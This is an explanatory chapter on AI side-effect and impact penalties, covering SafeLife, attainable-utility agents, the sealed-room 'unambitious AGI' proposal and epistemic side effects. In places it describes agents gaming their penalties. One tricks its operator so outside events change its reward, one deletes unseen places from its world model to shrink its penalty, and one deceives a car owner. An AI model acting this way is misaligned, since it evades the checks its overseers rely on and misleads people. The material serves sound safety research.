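An agent can protect a distant colony only if its model of the world includes the colony. Most of the calculations so far assume that it does, but an agent outside a simulation sees only part of its surroundings and has to learn its model from what it sees.

Learning of this kind tends to leave out places the agent never observes. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its errors in predicting the agent's observations. If a cellar has no effect on anything a household robot sees, leaving it out of the model causes no extra errors, so training does nothing to add it. The robot then forecasts no harm from flooding the cellar, whichever impact measure it uses. The flood might eventually rot the kitchen floor and so reveal the cellar, but only after the damage.

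### Damage that spreads across the board

The early experiments used small rooms, where little damage could go unseen. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger set of test environments in which a disturbance can travel far from the agent that caused it. The environments follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and all other cells stay as they are. Some patterns stand still, some oscillate and some travel across the grid.

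The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked goal area and one point for each red cell that disappears. Green patterns carry no reward, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone. The eight squares around the agent freeze, so walking past a moving pattern can disrupt it. Some boards also contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

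SafeLife's benchmark boards measure 26 by 26 squares, and their edges wrap round. A change can spread by at most one square per step, including diagonally, so at top speed it would reach the farthest square in 13 steps. An episode can last 1,000 steps. SafeLife therefore tests for effects at a distance, but every part of a board can be affected within a small fraction of a full-length episode.

### How SafeLife's score treats distance

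To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the board at the end of an episode with a copy on which the agent did nothing. Spawners make any single comparison unreliable, so they run both boards for another 1,000 steps. For each square x, they calculate ρ(x), the fraction of those 1,000 states in which x holds a green cell. The score is the earth mover distance between the two sets of fractions, which is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other by moving cells around. Moving a cell by s squares, counted horizontally and vertically, costs

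tanh(s/5)

This rises from 0 towards 1 as s increases. Adding or removing a cell costs 1.

For a small case, take a block of four green cells in a two-by-two square, which stands still if nothing disturbs it.

| What happens to the block | Score |
|---|---|
| It ends up one square to the right | 0.76 |
| It ends up five squares to the right | 3.0 |
| It disappears from beside the agent | 4 |
| It disappears from the far side of the board | 4 |

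In the first row, the old and new positions overlap in two squares, so only the other two cells need to move, by two squares each, which gives 2 × tanh(0.4). The last two rows are equal because s measures how far the cells move, regardless of their distance from the agent, so the score gives distant damage full weight.

Distance can still reduce the score by delaying the damage. A glider, one of the travelling patterns, moves one square diagonally every four steps. If the agent launches a glider that destroys the block 40 steps after the episode ends, the block is missing from 960 of the 1,000 states, and the score is about 3.84, ignoring any debris. On a much larger board, a glider launched at the end of the episode would take 900 steps to reach a block 225 squares away diagonally, and the score would be about 0.4, falling to zero for blocks more than 250 squares away.

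The score also works well in chaotic environments. A patch of random yellow cells regrows after the agent walks through it, and its averages end up close to what they would have been without the agent. Two runs without any agent still differ by roughly 10% of the number of random cells, but this error shrinks as the number of sampled states grows. As in Armstrong's hurricane example, the method averages before subtracting. Lindner and colleagues recommended building a penalty on the same principle, by comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances. In 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

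However, calculating SafeLife's score requires a full simulation of the board, and Wainwright and Eckersley intend the score only for testing. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes a system that trains a separate safety agent on side-effect information from the simulator, then measures side effects on boards not used in training. A household robot has no simulator from which to get this information about events in the cellar.

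### A penalty that attacks the scenery

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting value, excluding the agent's own square and its goals. The table shows results for removing red cells, as fractions of the maximum possible.

| Board | λ | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none possible |
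| Static | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none possible |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On static boards, the penalty reduced damage with a modest loss in performance. On boards with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 barely protected the green patterns and raised yellow side effects from 0.09, about the level of random error, to 0.91. The agent was destroying newly generated patterns to keep the board close to its starting state, which demonstrates a stasis incentive experimentally, on a board small enough for the agent to monitor and control. With a heavier penalty, the agent did almost nothing.

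In another task, the agent only had to walk to an exit. A penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, while green side effects stayed about the same.

### An auxiliary reward learned from a window

The attainable utility experiments in small rooms assigned a random reward to every state, which is impractical on a SafeLife board with billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead had the agent learn a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps. A variational autoencoder (a neural network) then learns to compress what the agent saw into one number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. The agent spends a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, then trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the usual attainable utility penalty.

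The next table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Creating patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

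Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. It did less damage than the attainable utility agent in the removal task and on the boards with more green cells, but it earned less reward in all four tasks, and usually none when there were spawners.

These results are encouraging because nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, but they are somewhat fragile. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the same boards they had trained on, and performance varied between sets of boards. When the researchers tried various settings on the first task, the standard setting left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which is the opposite of what Turner had found in small rooms, and the researchers could not explain why.

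The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 squares centred on itself, which covers all but 51 of the 676 squares on a board of the benchmark's size. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method in partially observed environments, and that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

That could happen on a larger board. Suppose a glider leaves the window and destroys a green pattern 42 squares away along the agent's row. The auxiliary reward depends on what the agent sees, and the window extends 12 squares in each direction, so the loss affects the reward only if the agent walks at least 30 squares towards the pattern. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, a reward 30 steps away has a weight of 0.40. If the pattern is 112 squares away, the walk takes 100 steps and the weight is 0.05. If pursuing the auxiliary reward would never take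 the agent in that direction, the weight is zero.

The agent might learn that gliders leaving the window tend to lower its later rewards, but only if it has often gone to see the damage. The autoencoder has a similar limitation, since it learns only from what the agent came across while acting at random.

### A sealed room and an outside world that stands still

An impact penalty can't cover effects on the outside world if the agent's model leaves that world out. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use a similar omission as a safety measure for an agent with no impact penalty. They try to ensure that the agent learns a model in which nothing it does to the outside world can affect its reward, so that it has no reason to seek power there.

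The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent acts to maximise only the current episode's reward. Its text can influence the outside world only after the door opens, when the episode's rewards are already final.

The agent has to learn that the room works this way. It might believe that its reward is whatever the operator enters, or whatever number is in a certain memory cell of the computer. As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, both models fit the evidence equally well. Under the second model, the agent might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later changes the cell. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the quantity it uses as reward does not depend on outside events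 caused by the agent's actions in the same episode.

To favour benign models, they limit memory. Each model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine can use only ℓ cells of working memory, while between episodes its memory is unlimited. Before seeing any evidence, the agent gives each model a weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. At the start of each episode, it adopts the single most probable model.

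A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to simulate those events during the episode, when memory is scarce. A benign model can postpone that simulation until the door opens. If two models make the same predictions, evidence can never change their relative weights. If one of them needs 20 more memory cells, the memory penalty makes it about a million times less probable than the other when β = 0.5, and 10⁴⁰ times less probable when β = 0.01.

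The theorem rests on an assumption about memory. Let μ be a perfectly accurate model. Cohen and colleagues assume that, for a small enough error ε, every model that is not benign but whose predictions stay within ε of the truth needs more memory during an episode than μ does. They then prove that

P(from some episode onwards, every model the agent adopts is benign) → 1 as β → 0

In the proof, the adopted model's predictions come within ε of the truth as evidence accumulates. If β is small enough, the adopted model will probably need no more memory than μ from some point on. By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would need more memory than μ, so the adopted model must be benign.

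The theorem sets no deadline for this and doesn't cover what the agent does before then. It also removes a motive for causing outside effects without giving the agent a motive to avoid them. If the agent's text includes a faulty design for a dam, the flood comes after the episode and doesn't affect the agent's reward. An impact measure that covered the valley below the dam would at least count the flood.

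### The case against the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues support the assumption with data from a public leaderboard for learning agents. Among agents that performed above the median, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept. The evidence is indirect because it suggests that larger environments usually take more memory to handle, while the assumption covers every accurate model that is not benign.

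One weakness is that μ has to be perfect, unlike its rivals. Suppose μ needs 1,000 cells. A rival might save 100 cells by simplifying the room and use 60 to model the outside world, for a total of 960. If the simplification barely reduces accuracy, the assumption is false. The agent would not necessarily adopt the rival, since a benign model with the same simplification would need only 900 cells, but the proof would no longer rule it out.

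Readers of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post about the work, won prizes for several objections. One, from David Krueger, concerned a model that reuses its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. The operator thinks about the world outside the room, so an accurate model of the room must already contain a rough picture of that world. Using that picture to forecast outside events might take very little extra memory.

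Wei Dai and Paul Christiano raised a stranger possibility, roughly that a short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants learn to predict the agent's observations and want to influence the agent. Between episodes, when memory is unlimited, the inhabitants could prepare a compact approximation for use during the next episode, and this model could be accurate but not benign.

Both objections target the assumption that representing more of the world always takes more memory. This is plausible if a model stores the room and the outside world separately, but less so if it uses the same parts for both. The result in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) still depends on this assumption. The agent also has to consider so many models of the entire world that nobody can run it to test which one it adopts.

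### When the agent can change its own model

In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel treat the world model as a problem on a par with choosing the baseline and the deviation measure, and they report little work on it. They propose a setting in which the agent has only a stream of observations and an imperfect model that predicts future observations.

An agent in this position can still count damage to a place it has never seen, if its model includes the possibility that the place exists. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the house has a cellar, and that letting the sink overflow would flood any cellar and cause damage of 10. The expected penalty for the overflow is 3. If a damp smell raises the probability to 90%, the penalty rises to 9. But if the impact measure compares only the robot's observations, a flood that the robot will never see adds nothing to the penalty, even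 if the robot is certain that the cellar exists.

Like Armstrong and Levinstein, Naiff and Goel worry that an agent might tamper with the forecasts that determine its penalty. They think the incentive to do this is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because an agent that has escaped its penalty is freer to pursue its goals in the real world. Remote places are especially vulnerable. The robot can't wash the dishes if it deletes the kitchen from its map, but deleting the cellar reduces its penalty from 9 to 0 without affecting how well it washes them.

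The robot has this incentive only if the penalty is calculated using its later model. If it evaluates the deletion using its present model, it predicts the flood and includes the damage in the penalty.

A model can also change for good reasons. Naiff and Goel want the measure to keep matching people's idea of low impact as the agent learns more. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI may benefit from changing its description of the world, in which case designers lose control over how coarse that description is. Limiting the AI's ability to predict consequences would not be a good solution either, since it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

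Lindner and colleagues also distinguish typical actions, which are useful for many tasks, from atypical ones. If the environment is very sensitive to a typical action, such as moving around, a penalty can paralyse the agent. Sensitivity to an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, is much less of a problem because the agent rarely needs to take it.

### How finely to divide the map

Even with a complete model, designers must still decide how to divide the world into regions. In a test case adapted from Arbital's page on low impact, an AI has to cool a data centre and can either cool the building normally or bring on an ice age. Counting displaced air molecules cannot distinguish the two plans, but comparing average temperatures over large areas can.

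Averages over large areas fail in a variation of the case where normal cooling shifts hurricanes unpredictably, while another plan steers them into industrial countries, which then emit less greenhouse gas. Suppose there are 100 regions and ten hurricanes a year, each in a different region. Under normal cooling, every region has a 10% chance of a hurricane. Under the steering plan, ten industrial regions are certain to have one and the other 90 have none.

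The worldwide number of hurricanes is ten under both plans, so a variable for it adds nothing to the penalty. With a separate variable for each region, normal cooling still scores zero, but steering changes ten probabilities by 0.9 and 90 by 0.1, for a total penalty of 18. A list of variables therefore needs both broad averages and regional detail, but an agent that learns its own description of the world may keep only one of them.

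Regional detail does not help if the variables record the wrong kind of change. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one process releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another releases two tonnes of poison, the AI receives a smaller penalty for the poison. Recording where the waste goes would not correct this, because ten tonnes of oxygen in a town would still incur a larger penalty than two tonnes of poison.

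Naiff and Goel see an advantage in asking people about impact rather than value, since people who disagree about whether a change is good may still agree that it is large. When people disagree about its size, the agent could use the highest estimate. A remote region would then get substantial weight if even one person cared strongly about it. This would protect places that most people ignore, but it could also bring back the huge penalties on distant matter discussed earlier.

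### Changes in what people know

Some side effects change what people know while leaving the physical world almost as it was. Klassen and co-authors call these epistemic side effects. For example, a robot tidying a bedroom might move an inhaler from the bedside drawer to a cupboard. The robot could put it back in a few steps, so a reachability penalty is tiny. The robot's own prospects hardly change either, because it knows where the inhaler is. But the owner doesn't know it was moved, and will look in the drawer after waking at night unable to breathe.

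Comparing the owner's brain states before and after the robot moved the inhaler would not detect the problem, because the owner still believes that it is in the drawer. Moving it made that belief false. To count the loss, the robot needs to model what the owner believes and compare it with the facts. The false belief has in practice made the cupboard inaccessible to the owner, however close it is.

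An AI can also reduce what people are able to know about a region that it cannot affect. Suppose a telescope records a supernova in a galaxy that no signal from Earth can ever reach, and an AI deletes the only copy of the recording to free disk space. A measure of changes in the galaxy gives zero, because the deletion changes nothing there. But the supernova's light has already passed Earth, so people cannot record it again.

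Penalising all changes in belief would give an AI a reason to keep people from learning things. In another case adapted from Arbital's page, an AI paints a car pink, and the owner notices and posts the news online. The post changes the data on many computers and the beliefs of many people in ways that are hard to reverse. If the AI is penalised for departing from a world in which nobody heard the news, it has a reason to trick the owner into not noticing the new colour. Likewise, a penalty on new beliefs would discourage the robot from telling the owner where the inhaler is. Penalising only the loss of true beliefs would encourage the robot to tell the owner, and would give the AI no reason to hide the car's colour.

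### Learning impact from human ratings

Naiff and Goel suggest that an AI could learn what counts as impact from human feedback, the method developers use to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. People would rate the effects of the AI's actions, and a separate classifier would learn to predict their ratings. If the classifier were trained after the AI had built its world model, and the training left that model unchanged, the learned idea of impact would be less likely to fail when the AI learned more. They add that the AI may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

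Ratings have the same blind spot as the SafeLife window if raters see only what the AI sees. When a language-model agent working through a command line deletes a shared file, it may receive only a single line confirming the deletion, while programs on other computers stop working. A rater who sees only that line would probably call the action minor. The coverage of the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise depends on the scoring functions that designers choose. A function that receives only the agent's own text can penalise damage on other computers only if that text gives some sign of it.
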